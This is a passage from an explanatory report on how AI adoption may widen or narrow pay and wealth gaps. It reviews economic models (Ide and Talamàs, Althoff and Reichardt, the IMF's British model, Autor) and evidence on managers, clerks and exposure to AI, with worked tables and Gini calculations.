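Many of the highest incomes come from owning companies rather than working for them. A founder who hands the daily running of a business to AI gives up a salary but keeps the shares, which become more valuable if the AI is cheaper. Labour income inequality would fall because a very large salary had disappeared, even if the founder became richer.

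### Who gets the savings, and who decides

The owners may also keep what a company saves by employing fewer managers. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that profits at American non-financial companies reached 15.2 percent of the value they added in the second quarter of 2026, close to the highest level since the Second World War. The investment bank Morgan Stanley attributed the increase to companies raising prices while their costs barely changed, and doubted that it would last. But companies that can raise prices when their costs haven't risen are under little pressure to cut prices when costs fall.

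Shares are concentrated among the people high-skill automation would displace. Lichtenberg reports that the top fifth of American earners hold 87 percent of directly owned shares and mutual funds. A displaced executive may therefore recover part of a lost salary through dividends and rising share prices, while a displaced clerk probably cannot. How much this offsets the narrowing of the wage gap depends on how much income shifts from labour to capital.

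Senior managers also have a say in which jobs their companies automate. Manning points out that as AI takes over more of the work, firms will have to choose between promoting their least experienced staff to oversee it and keeping their current managers. Manning thinks the junior staff are unlikely to benefit by default. Executives can remove the managers beneath them while keeping their own jobs, and they may sincerely believe their own work is the hardest to automate.

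Shareholders have a reason to resist this, because replacing an executive who costs millions is an obvious way to save money if software can do the job. A competitor with cheaper management could also charge lower prices. These pressures work slowly where boards are loyal to the chief executive or the company has few rivals. They work faster on lower-level managers, whose superiors make the decision and keep the budget.

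Predictions that machines would replace senior managers date back to at least 2014, when a McKinsey report cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo declared the end of managers' comparative advantage and gave the example of a Hong Kong venture-capital firm with an algorithm on its board. More recent evidence on pay suggests that seniority still offers protection. An IESE Business School study of 138 million workers, described by Lichtenberg, found that starting pay at firms exposed to AI fell most for junior roles, fell less for mid-level roles, and stayed the same or rose for senior roles. These firms also hired fewer junior staff relative to mid-level staff.

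## When AI does the work and when it gives the advice

Managers and clerks work together, but task models treat them only as rivals for the same work. A specialist in a support centre is worth more when many agents need help, and an agent gets more done with a good specialist to ask. If AI replaces one of them, the other's pay changes too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) find that who gains and who loses depends on how much the AI knows and whether it can work alone or only advise people.

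### Knowledge hierarchies

The model builds on an idea that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. In a knowledge hierarchy, the people at the bottom try every problem and pass on the ones they can't solve, which keeps the most knowledgeable people free for hard cases. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs give each person a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. A "worker" spends all their time on one problem. A worker who gets stuck asks a "solver", and each request takes up a fixed fraction *h* of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer either. One solver can therefore support this many workers:

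team size = 1 ÷ (*h* × share of problems the workers cannot solve)

If *h* is a half, a solver can support four workers who each solve half their problems, or eight who each solve three quarters. A solver can support a larger team when its workers are better, and a better solver helps everyone on the team succeed more often. So the best solvers end up with the best workers, and pay rises steeply at the top.

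In the paper's main illustration, *h* is a half and knowledge is spread evenly, so a person with knowledge of 0.9 is at the 90th percentile. Before AI, the bottom 76 percent are workers and the rest are solvers. The AI's knowledge is either 0.425, like a typical worker's, or 0.85, like a solver's. The table applies the model's wage formulas to this illustration, with each solved problem worth $100.

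| Person's knowledge | Before AI | Worker-level AI, works alone | Solver-level AI, works alone | Solver-level AI, only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $36 | $27 | $43 | $85 |
| 50th percentile | $62 | $50 | $64 | $85 |
| 90th percentile | $114 | $165 | $103 | $94 |
| Highest | $158 | $200 | $200 | $124 |
| Gini of wages | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

An AI that works alone can also give advice. An AI that only advises cannot take on a problem by itself.

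### An AI that answers customers

Klarna's customer service assistant is one of the paper's examples of an AI that works alone. In the model, computing power is so plentiful that some AI always works without human help. Competition sets the AI's rent at what it produces alone, which is $42.50 for the worker-level AI. A person with the same knowledge earned about $57.50 before AI and can now earn no more than $42.50.

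The most knowledgeable solver earns more with AI. Before AI, this solver led a team of about eight and a half people who each produced $100 and earned $81. With AI, the team shrinks to three and a half machines, but each costs $42.50, so the solver keeps $57.50 per machine instead of $19 per person.

The least knowledgeable workers lose because the best solvers now spend their time on problems the AI can't solve, leaving human workers with help from people who know less than the previous solvers did. For a worker who can't solve any problems alone, output falls by $23, while the cost of the solver's time falls by only $14.

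In a support centre, this would mean a chatbot answers most customers, the top specialists handle what it cannot, and some experienced agents get promoted to help the remaining human agents. The promotion does not always come with a raise. In the example, a person at the 55th percentile goes from worker to solver but earns $57 instead of $66, and only people above about the 61st percentile gain.

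Other professions show some sign of this. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts have less contact with senior partners now that AI does tasks they used to do together. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal.

A worker-level AI can still raise the lowest wage if it knows enough. In this example, that happens once the AI's knowledge passes about 0.71, just below that of the best human workers, because the AI can then give useful advice as well as compete.

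### An AI that also takes the escalated cases

Suppose the support centre's AI can also settle the disputes that agents used to pass to specialists. New agents can now ask the AI for help, at a lower cost than they once paid for a specialist with the same knowledge. The lowest wage rises from $36 to $43.

Some people who used to be solvers go back to routine work. In the example, these are the people between the 76th and 85th percentiles, but wages fall for a wider group, from about the 63rd percentile to the 95th. The wage of a person at the 85th percentile, who knows exactly as much as the AI, falls from $100 to $85.

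The most knowledgeable 5 percent gain because the AI that competes with ordinary specialists also gives top specialists cheap machines to oversee. The best specialist can oversee 13 machines, keep $15 from each, and earn $200.

This complicates the claim that automating highly paid work narrows pay gaps. In the two-group model of high-skill automation, the highly skilled lose as a group relative to everyone else. Here the upper middle loses, while people at both ends gain. The Gini drops from 0.22 to 0.19, and the upper-half and lower-half gaps both narrow, but the ratio of the highest wage to the lowest rises from 4.4 to 4.7. In a support centre, the pay gap between new agents and the team leaders and ordinary specialists above them would shrink, while the best expert's lead over everyone, including new agents, would grow.

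In a presentation at the Bank of Spain in November 2025, Ide and Talamàs summed up their result by saying that autonomous AI raises labour income inequality. In this example, worker-level AI raises inequality on every measure. The effect of solver-level AI depends on whether inequality is measured across the whole distribution or only between its two ends.

### An AI that coaches human agents

If the same solver-level AI can only advise, it no longer competes with workers or provides solvers with a cheap team. It also becomes free in the model, because computing power that isn't needed for advice has no other use. Workers who rely on it therefore keep everything they produce with its help. In the example, the bottom 73 percent rely on it, and each earns $85.

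The most knowledgeable person's wage falls from $158 to $124 because people who used to need an expert can now ask the AI. With other settings the top wage can rise, but never as much as when the AI works alone.

A Gini of 0.02 follows from assuming that advice is free and that everyone can use it equally well, so it is not a realistic forecast. The comparison with an AI that works alone is more informative. Even an AI adviser with a worker's knowledge raises the lowest wage from $36 to about $43, while the same AI working alone cuts it to $27.

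This fits the customer support experiment, in which the assistant helped novices most and the best agents hardly at all. Ide and Talamàs argue that most studies with this result tested AI that gives advice, and that the result may not carry over to AI that does the work. They also cite a study of US job advertisements, which found that employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after ChatGPT's release. That is roughly what you would expect if employers were treating AI as a basic worker.

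### More output or narrower pay gaps

Total output in the model is always higher when AI can work alone, because restricting it to advice leaves computing power idle. A law requiring a human on every customer call would therefore narrow pay gaps but also reduce total output.

Restricting AI to giving advice does not necessarily lower total wages. With the solver-level AI in the example, total wages are about 22 percent higher when it can only advise, and the extra output from letting it work alone goes to the owners of the computing power. With the worker-level AI, total wages are higher when it can work alone, but the gains go to the top two fifths of people and everyone else loses. A government concerned about wages would therefore need to know how capable the AI is before deciding whether to restrict it, and the answer could change within a few years.

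Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI could compete with ordinary workers in a rich country and with solvers in a poorer one. This is because a person needs more knowledge to become a solver in a country where people know more or where asking for help is easier.

### Limits of the model

Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more problems worth solving than people and machines to work on them, so nobody in their model is unemployed. They show that if computing power outgrew the supply of problems, everyone who knew less than the AI would lose their job. The assumption seriously limits how well the model applies to customer service, because customers have a limited number of questions.

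In the model, knowledge has only one dimension, so any person or AI that can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. Real AI agents and chatbots are better at some parts of a job than others, so the people whose pay falls most may not be next to each other in the pay ranking.

The gains at the top also require some people to know more than the AI. If the AI knew as much as the best human, the most knowledgeable people would lose as well. Ide and Talamàs mention a textbook example in which such an AI eliminates labour income inequality. Even with a weaker AI, the most knowledgeable people can lose if asking for help takes so much time that teams are small.

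The model's solvers only answer questions, while real managers also hire people, set targets and settle quarrels. The model also covers only knowledge work, so the workers at the bottom are junior clerks or agents, not cleaners. Better pay for these clerks and agents would narrow gaps within offices but could widen the gap between them and the lowest-paid workers in the country.

### Are companies employing fewer managers?

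Staff seem to take some questions to AI that they used to take to their boss. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) describes a study in which this freed up managers' time. A manager with more time can supervise more people, and a small change in team size can remove many management posts. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a model of AI in organisations, each manager's team size affects the number of people at every level below. A company with 4,096 front-line staff needs 585 managers in four layers if each manager supervises 8 people, but 273 in three layers if each supervises 16.

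However, *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that as automation of workers' tasks advances, the best team size can shrink before it grows.

The most detailed evidence on layers of hierarchy comes from Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*. Because few companies publish their organisation charts, Ewens and Giroud used online CVs to track how people at more than 3,100 US public companies moved between jobs, and inferred from those moves which jobs ranked above others. The average company had ten layers. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a company's job advertisements asking for AI skills was associated with about 6 percent fewer layers, or a little over half a layer in an average company.

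The estimate is imprecise, significant only at the 10 percent level, and most of the data, which run from 2016 to 2023, predate ChatGPT. A company that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganising for other reasons. But an earlier study by Tania Babina and colleagues, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, found a similar pattern. As companies invested in AI, the share of junior staff rose and the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell.

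*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched payments to AI companies with employment records at 21,559 US firms. It compared firms that had started paying for generative AI with similar spenders that had not started yet. Over two years, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased their total staff by about 10 percent, their entry-level staff by 12 percent, and their managers and other senior staff by about 7 percent. The share of managers and other senior staff in the workforce fell by 1.5 percentage points at these firms and rose slightly at firms that spent less.

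The firms that used AI most were still hiring managers, but more slowly than they hired everyone else. The growth was statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Firms may also buy a lot of AI because they are already growing. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data, and the third works for the firm that supplied the employment records. The finding on junior staff conflicts with the payroll evidence that young people are losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, although the two studies group workers differently.

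National statistics show no collapse in management either. The economist Gad Levanon compared predictions of which jobs AI would affect with official US employment figures for 2025. Clerical and sales employment fell sharply, while growth sped up in many professional and managerial occupations, even though one widely used ranking had put managers, analysts and lawyers among the occupations most at risk. According to the four-step argument, pay gaps should widen when clerks lose jobs and managers as a group do not, as in these figures.

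### Telling AI apart from ordinary cost-cutting

However, about 41 percent of employees said their company had removed layers of management in the previous year, according to research by the consultancy Korn Ferry cited by Fortune reporter Goldman (2026). In a later Korn Ferry survey of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries, the figure was 42 percent over two years, according to InternetUA's *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026). That report lists AI, lower costs and faster decisions among the reasons. These answers are compatible with rising numbers of managers overall, because a company can remove a layer in one division while adding managers in another.

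Much of the cutting of middle managers began too early for AI to explain it. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility has left middle management* reports that middle managers made up 32 percent of layoffs in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2019. Few companies in 2023 had AI that could do much of a manager's job. The paper also cites employment records showing that the number of managerial posts fell by 6.1 percent between May 2022 and May 2025. That period starts six months before ChatGPT's release, when interest rates were already rising.

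Some companies that laid off middle managers told pollsters they had hired too many people during the pandemic, while others wanted faster workflows or blamed the economy, according to *Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off*.

Ordinary software can have the same effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* studied tools that let teams assign and track their own work. Companies that adopted them later hired fewer managers per non-manager and asked for fewer skills in job ads for managers. A company that buys such software and an AI system in the same year may attribute the software's effects to the AI.

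Forecasts of management job losses also go well beyond the evidence. NYSSCPA's *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that by 2026 one company in five would use AI to eliminate more than half of its middle-management posts, but notes that middle managers were still a growing share of the US labour force.

In a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, described in Tilo's *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (2026), 38 percent expected AI to reduce the number of middle managers, 36 percent expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders, and only 4 percent expected cuts among top executives. Similarly, when AI takes the escalated cases in the model, the losses fall below the very top. But the leaders surveyed were partly judging their own jobs.

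### What happens to managers' pay

Pay affects the spread of earnings more than headcount does, but there is much less evidence on pay. None of these studies of management layers and posts shows that AI has lowered managers' wages. In the IESE study, starting pay held up best in senior roles.

If AI lets each manager supervise more people, pay gaps could widen among managers before they narrow. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), AI reduces the time a manager spends coordinating each employee, and the most skilled managers may save the most time. They can then take over other managers' teams, and their pay rises relative to the others'. But some decisions still need a person, which limits how many people anyone can supervise. If that limit is the same for every manager, the others eventually catch up and the pay gap closes.

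Flatter companies might also have smaller pay gaps between the chief executive and ordinary staff. Ewens and Giroud found that, among companies of similar size in the same industry, chief executives earn more relative to the median worker in those with more layers. Because this finding comes from comparing different companies, it does not show that a chief executive who removes a layer of managers will take a pay cut. Shareholders may well reward the savings with a raise.

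## Models in which AI narrows pay gaps

An AI that only gives advice narrows pay gaps because it lets people with little knowledge solve hard problems. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models the whole US labour market and includes a similar effect, simplification, in which AI lowers the skill that tasks require. In the paper's main scenario, the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24 percent.

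In this model, AI can also automate a task, or it can save people time on the task whatever their skill, which Althoff and Reichardt call augmentation.

### How AI opens up better-paid jobs

Althoff and Reichardt gave each worker five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) and each task a required level of each skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone at level 2 in reading can follow step-by-step instructions for filling in a form, and someone at level 4 can understand a management email about new personnel policies. They had language models rate 19,530 individual tasks because the occupational database O*NET rates skills only for whole occupations.

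They then turned to the survey that has followed the same group of Americans since 1979, which records test scores as well as jobs and wages. By comparing the pay of people who had the skills for their jobs with the pay of people who fell short, they estimated the cost of lacking a skill:

productivity = general ability × exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

The shortfall is how many levels a worker is below the requirement. Because the formula squares it, being two levels short lowers productivity about four times as much as being one level short. The table applies the formula to a single skill, with a fully qualified worker's productivity set at 100.

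| Worker's shortfall | Productivity before AI | Productivity if AI lowers the requirement by one level | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| One level | 96 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Two levels | 84 | 96 | 14% |
| Three levels | 67 | 84 | 25% |

The least qualified workers gain the most. Some of them can now earn more by moving to an occupation that used to be too hard for them, and their arrival holds down pay there. Pay gaps therefore narrow both within and between occupations.

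Althoff and Reichardt again used language models, this time to forecast AI's effect on every task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time, can complete 22 percent of tasks almost entirely by itself, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one level.

### Why automation hardly affects pay gaps in this model

The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Without simplification, the ratio would rise slightly.

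Augmentation and automation have little effect on pay gaps because they tend to help everyone in an occupation by about the same percentage. They could widen the gaps between occupations, but falling prices offset most of this effect. Suppose AI raises lawyers' productivity by 20 percent relative to other workers', and the number of lawyers stays the same. Clients buy the extra legal work only if it gets cheaper. Given the model's estimate of how readily customers switch, the price falls by about 11 percent, so each lawyer brings in only 7 percent more.

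Augmentation and automation explain the rise in average wages, which is 28 percent in the moderate scenario. Augmentation alone would raise wages by 22 percent and automation alone by 8 percent, while simplification alone would lower them by 3 percent. People in the model learn by doing tasks that are a little too hard for them, and AI takes away some of that practice, so average verbal skill drops from 3.58 to 3.34 on the seven-level scale.

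The results compare two long-run outcomes, one without AI and one in which everyone has spent a whole career with it. With AI, someone who would otherwise have become a secretary can train for a different job. The results therefore make automation look less harmful than it would be for a secretary who is 50 when it arrives.

### Office jobs shrink even as pay gaps narrow

In this forecast, office and administrative support does worse than any other broad occupational group. Its wage bill, the total pay of everyone in it, shrinks even though average wages in the economy rise by more than a quarter. Of the detailed occupations, financial clerks, a group that includes bookkeepers, lose the most, followed by secretaries and administrative assistants. The group that includes customer service representatives ranks eleventh from the bottom. Building, cleaning and maintenance work is among the biggest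 gainers, with higher average pay but fewer workers.

Althoff and Reichardt therefore agree with much of the four-step argument about office jobs, but not with its conclusion about pay. In their model, former clerks can move into work that AI has made easier, and low-paid jobs pay more than before. They estimate that for most people already working when AI arrives, the benefit is worth as much as a permanent raise of 15 to 45 percent, after accounting for the cost of changing occupation. The benefit varies most among older workers, because some have spent decades on skills that lose value. If AI saved people no time on the tasks they kept, a small number of workers would be worse off.

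### How reliable is the simplification forecast?

The large wage gains depend on AI being cheap to adopt. In surveys from 2024, less educated workers used AI less than better educated colleagues in the same occupation. Althoff and Reichardt inferred that adopting AI costs an employer between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the workers who learn most slowly. When they included this cost, the ratio of 90th to 10th percentile wages still fell by 15 percent, but average wages rose by only 0.3 percent. Because average wages barely rose, pay gaps can narrow that much only if some people's wages fall.

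The model also starts with less inequality than the survey data it is based on. In the model, a worker at the 90th percentile earns 2.96 times as much as one at the 10th, compared with 4.01 times in the data.

The biggest doubt is whether less skilled workers can get the better jobs. In the model, every change of occupation carries the same penalty, equivalent to losing about 29 percent of a wage. AI may help a claims clerk understand a legal question, but the clerk cannot practise law without a licence. McKinsey's estimate that 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential suggests that such barriers are common.

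Some evidence supports the idea that AI simplifies work. Since 2022, employers have advertised for less specialized expertise in the occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify most, and the decline has accelerated. Althoff and Reichardt also cite an experiment in which AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. That experiment is more relevant to national pay gaps than a comparison of novices and experts in one call centre.

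The example of radiologists is less convincing. Between 2016 and 2024, as AI tools spread through US radiology departments, the number of radiologists grew by 23 percent, more than twice the average for all occupations, while their pay grew more slowly than average. This is what we would expect if AI had simplified the job. But radiologists must still qualify as doctors, so AI cannot have opened the job to less educated people.

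Young people's employment has so far fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, which is also evidence against the idea that AI narrows pay gaps. If AI were letting inexperienced people do skilled work, employers should want more of them. AI that makes a task easy enough for a beginner may also soon be able to do the task by itself.

Losing junior jobs could also make senior jobs harder to reach. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people build skills in early jobs and use them later in more productive ones. Automating junior tasks shifts more of a career's earnings to its later years, so fewer people choose careers that depend on experience, and the supply of experienced workers falls. If the automation saves little money, total output ends up lower in the long run. A call centre that replaced its new agents with a chatbot might struggle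 to find experienced team leaders ten years later.

### The IMF's model of Britain

AI could also narrow pay gaps by taking work from the well-paid, as Webb forecast from patents in 2019. In the IMF working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli tested the idea in a model that also includes what people own.

The study used a survey of 28,588 British employees from 2016 to 2020. It ranked occupations by how much AI's abilities overlap with those the job needs, and classed the top occupations, which together make up 30 percent of all hours worked, as exposed to AI. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile were in exposed occupations, compared with only 15 percent at the 10th. The study applied the same cutoff to an index of routine work to measure exposure to older automation. By that measure, nearly half of the workers with the lowest incomes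 were exposed, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those with high incomes.

In the model, a group's wage depends on how much of its work machines have taken over and on how much the economy produces:

wage = share of tasks people still do × weight of the group's work in the economy × total output ÷ number of workers in the group

In the main AI scenario, output grows by 10.6 percent. If machines' share of high earners' tasks rises from 40 to 46 percent while other people keep all of their tasks, high earners' share of their own tasks falls by a tenth, from 60 to 54 percent.

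| | High earners' pay | Everyone else's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over tasks | −10% | 0% |
| Output then grows by 10.6% | −0.5% | +10.6% |
| High earners' work also gains weight | +7.5% | +6.2% |

Each row shows the cumulative change. The last row adds complementarity, meaning that AI makes the work people still do more valuable. An executive might lose the task of writing reports but make better decisions with the reports AI writes. If high earners' work is a third of the economy and its weight rises by 8 percent, the weight of everyone else's work has to fall by 4 percent, because the weights must add up to one. In this invented example, this shift turns a narrower pay gap into a slightly wider one.

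Rockall and colleagues estimated complementarity from working conditions that make an employer less likely to replace a person with AI. It rises with income up to about the 80th percentile and then levels off, so it mostly helps people who are already well paid. The next table shows how complementarity affects their results. Changes in the Gini are in percentage points, so a change of −1.73 would lower a Gini of 0.400 to 0.383.

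| | Older routine automation | AI takes over tasks | AI also makes remaining work more valuable | AI takes over tasks and firms choose how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Average wages | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| Total output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |

AI narrows wage gaps in all three scenarios, but complementarity removes most of the narrowing. The gaps narrow most when firms decide how much AI to adopt, because replacing a highly paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one.

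These results leave out the ripple effect, because workers in the model cannot change occupation. If displaced managers competed with clerks, pay gaps would narrow less. The forecast also assumes AI will take over about as much work between 2014 and 2048 as older automation did between 1980 and 2014, except in the version where firms choose. The exposure index dates from 2021, before chatbots could handle customer complaints.

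### Narrower wage gaps and wider wealth gaps

Output grows by at least 10% in the AI scenarios, but average wages hardly change. Most of the gain goes to the owners of machines and software. Firms need more of this capital as they automate more tasks, and the return on it rises because supply does not fully keep up with demand.

High-income workers own most of the wealth in the British survey, and they keep more of it in shares and similar assets, which gain when returns rise. In the main AI scenario, their wages fall, but their extra income from capital more than makes up for the loss. Wage gaps therefore narrow, but the highest-income workers pull further ahead once capital income is counted.

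Governments could tax capital to limit this. When Rockall and colleagues added a 15 percent capital tax to the version of their model in which firms choose how much AI to adopt, the wealth Gini was 3.7 points lower and the wage Gini 3.4 points lower after the government paid out the proceeds. But output was 26.9 percent lower and average wages 11.8 percent lower, because firms adopted less AI and used capital less efficiently.

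### Autor's case for rebuilding middle-class jobs

David Autor, who helped establish the idea of job polarization, thinks AI could help reverse that polarization. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he writes that computers made information easier to get, which made doctors, lawyers and managers more valuable because they decided what to do with it.

Autor argues that by helping people make decisions, AI could let workers with less training do some of the work now reserved for elite professionals, which would raise the less-trained workers' pay and make health care, education and legal advice cheaper.

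Autor's main example predates AI. In the early 1960s, American nurses and doctors worried about a shortage of family doctors created the job of nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Creating the job required new courses, certification and a long fight with the doctors' lobby over the law. Electronic medical records later made the job easier. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900.

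The nurse practitioner example shows that work can move from an elite profession to a larger group, but it is weaker evidence that this narrows pay gaps. Nurse practitioners need a master's degree, and registered nurses already earn well above the median. A raise for someone above roughly the 70th percentile increases the Gini coefficient, so shifting work from doctors to nurses makes pay more equal only if it also holds down doctors' pay or if lower-paid people move up into nursing.

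Bookkeepers would be a better test, because they already understand accounts and American accountants earn about $33,000 a year more than they do. If AI helped bookkeepers do accountants' work, middle-paid people would earn more and a well-paid profession would face more competition. But employers would have to accept bookkeepers without accounting degrees, and the AI would have to be able to guide bookkeepers but not do the work alone.

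Autor accepts that AI will not turn untrained people into experts. A video about replacing a fuse box can help someone who knows how to handle electrical wiring, but it is dangerous for anyone else. Training matters for professionals too. In one experiment, radiologists' diagnoses did not improve when they had an AI assistant, although the AI was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of them. They often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones.

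Autor calls the argument a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast, and warns that the workers whose expertise AI makes worthless are unlikely to be those whose expertise it makes valuable. A 55-year-old secretary may gain nothing from a new career path for young nurses. Autor also expected AI mainly to advise people who make decisions, but companies have since begun to hand it whole conversations with customers.

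### Who is exposed to AI, and who uses it

Most measures of exposure suggest that AI affects well-paid workers more. According to Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), workers in the most exposed American jobs earned an average of $33 an hour in 2022, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs.

Data on actual use give a similar average, but it can be misleading. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure based on the work tasks that people give Claude, which counts a task fully if Claude does it alone and as half if Claude only helps. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than the 30 percent of workers who had no exposure. But the most exposed occupations include customer service representatives and data entry keyers. The average is high because that group also includes well-paid programmers and analysts,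 and because the workers with no exposure include cooks, dishwashers and bartenders.

Programmers and data entry keyers could both lose work to AI, but a pay cut for programmers would lower the Gini coefficient, while one for data entry keyers would raise it.

The San Francisco Fed's *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* finds a similar pattern lower down the pay range, where exposed workers tend to be older, better educated and better paid than lower-income workers as a whole. This description fits clerks better than cleaners. The Fed also met with nearly 60 employers, colleges and other organisations, and those building AI into their operations already reported effects on employment.

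How people use AI may matter more for pay than how much they use it. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) found that people in jobs more exposed to AI earned slightly more on average. Wages tended to be higher where AI was used to help workers and lower where it was used to automate tasks. AI may not have caused this difference, but the pattern fits the idea that AI helps professionals and replaces clerks.

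Surveys of workers show an even larger divide. The news article *Workers who want AI training the most are using it the least* reports New York Fed figures showing that 15.9 percent of workers earning less than $50,000 had adopted AI, compared with 66.3 percent of those earning more than $200,000. But such surveys cannot measure how many workers AI replaces. When an employer installs a chatbot, a customer service agent does not become an AI user and may lose their job.

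### Why the forecasts disagree

Acemoglu and Loebbing expect AI to widen pay gaps, mainly because in their model AI reaches the lowest-paid workers' tasks before the highest-paid workers'. The other two forecasts differ from theirs, and from each other, in more than the order in which AI reaches tasks.

| | Whose tasks AI takes over | Whether AI makes skilled jobs easier to enter | Whether workers can change jobs | Effect on pay gaps |
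|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Loebbing | Mostly those of lower-paid workers | No | Yes, by moving to simpler or more complex tasks | Widen |
| Rockall and colleagues | Mostly those of high earners | No | No | Narrow, but hardly at all if AI also helps high earners |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Those of office workers most of all | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Narrow |

Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted their model to older machines that could do almost none of the most complex work, so recent evidence on which workers AI affects favours the IMF's view over theirs.

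But AI can reach a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of workers whom AI can fully replace is tied to the price of AI, so it falls as AI gets cheaper, and the gap between them and workers whom AI complements widens. As this happens, the size of the gap does not depend on how many people are in each group. Retraining a clerk for work that AI complements would help that clerk, but would not raise the pay of the remaining clerks. Pay gaps therefore widen if AI can replace mainly clerks, and narrow if it can replace mainly analysts and lawyers. So far, starting pay has held up best in senior jobs, and employment has fallen most clearly among young people, which suggests that AI is not yet replacing many high earners.

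In Althoff and Reichardt's model, high earners can keep their tasks and still lose their pay advantage if enough other people become able to do the same work. Their forecast of narrower pay gaps is therefore more robust than the IMF's if AI mostly helps professionals. But it is more vulnerable to licences and degree requirements that keep other people out, and to employers choosing not to hire anyone.

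The forecasts also count different kinds of income. Althoff and Reichardt cover only wages, but acknowledge that AI could also affect inequality through business profits and returns on capital. The same IMF results can support opposite conclusions about whether wages will become more equal and whether living standards will.

### Both arguments can be right

Automating routine office work can widen pay gaps even if AI as a whole narrows them. In the ten-worker example, suppose AI first pushes two office workers into low-paid jobs and later cuts both managers' pay from 100 to 70.

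| What happens | Who earns what | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | three on 20, five on 40, two on 100 | 0.300 |
| Two office workers fall to 20 | five on 20, three on 40, two on 100 | 0.348 |
| Both managers' pay then falls to 70 | five on 20, three on 40, two on 70 | 0.272 |
| Managers' pay falls to 70 but office workers keep their jobs | three on 20, five on 40, two on 70 | 0.225 |

After both changes, earnings are more equal than at the start, as the narrowing forecasts predict. They would have been even more equal, with a Gini of 0.225, if the office jobs had not been lost. Managers' pay has to fall below 80 before the drop outweighs the loss of office jobs.

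If AI replaces customer service agents several years before it replaces many managers, pay gaps will widen first and will narrow later only if managers also lose out. The former office workers' pay stays at its reduced level of 20 whether or not the gaps later narrow.

Total pay in the example falls from 460 to 360. If the missing 100 becomes profit and the two managers own all the shares, each receives 50 on top of a salary of 70, which raises their incomes to 120. The Gini for income from all sources is then 0.387, even though the Gini for earnings has fallen to 0.272.
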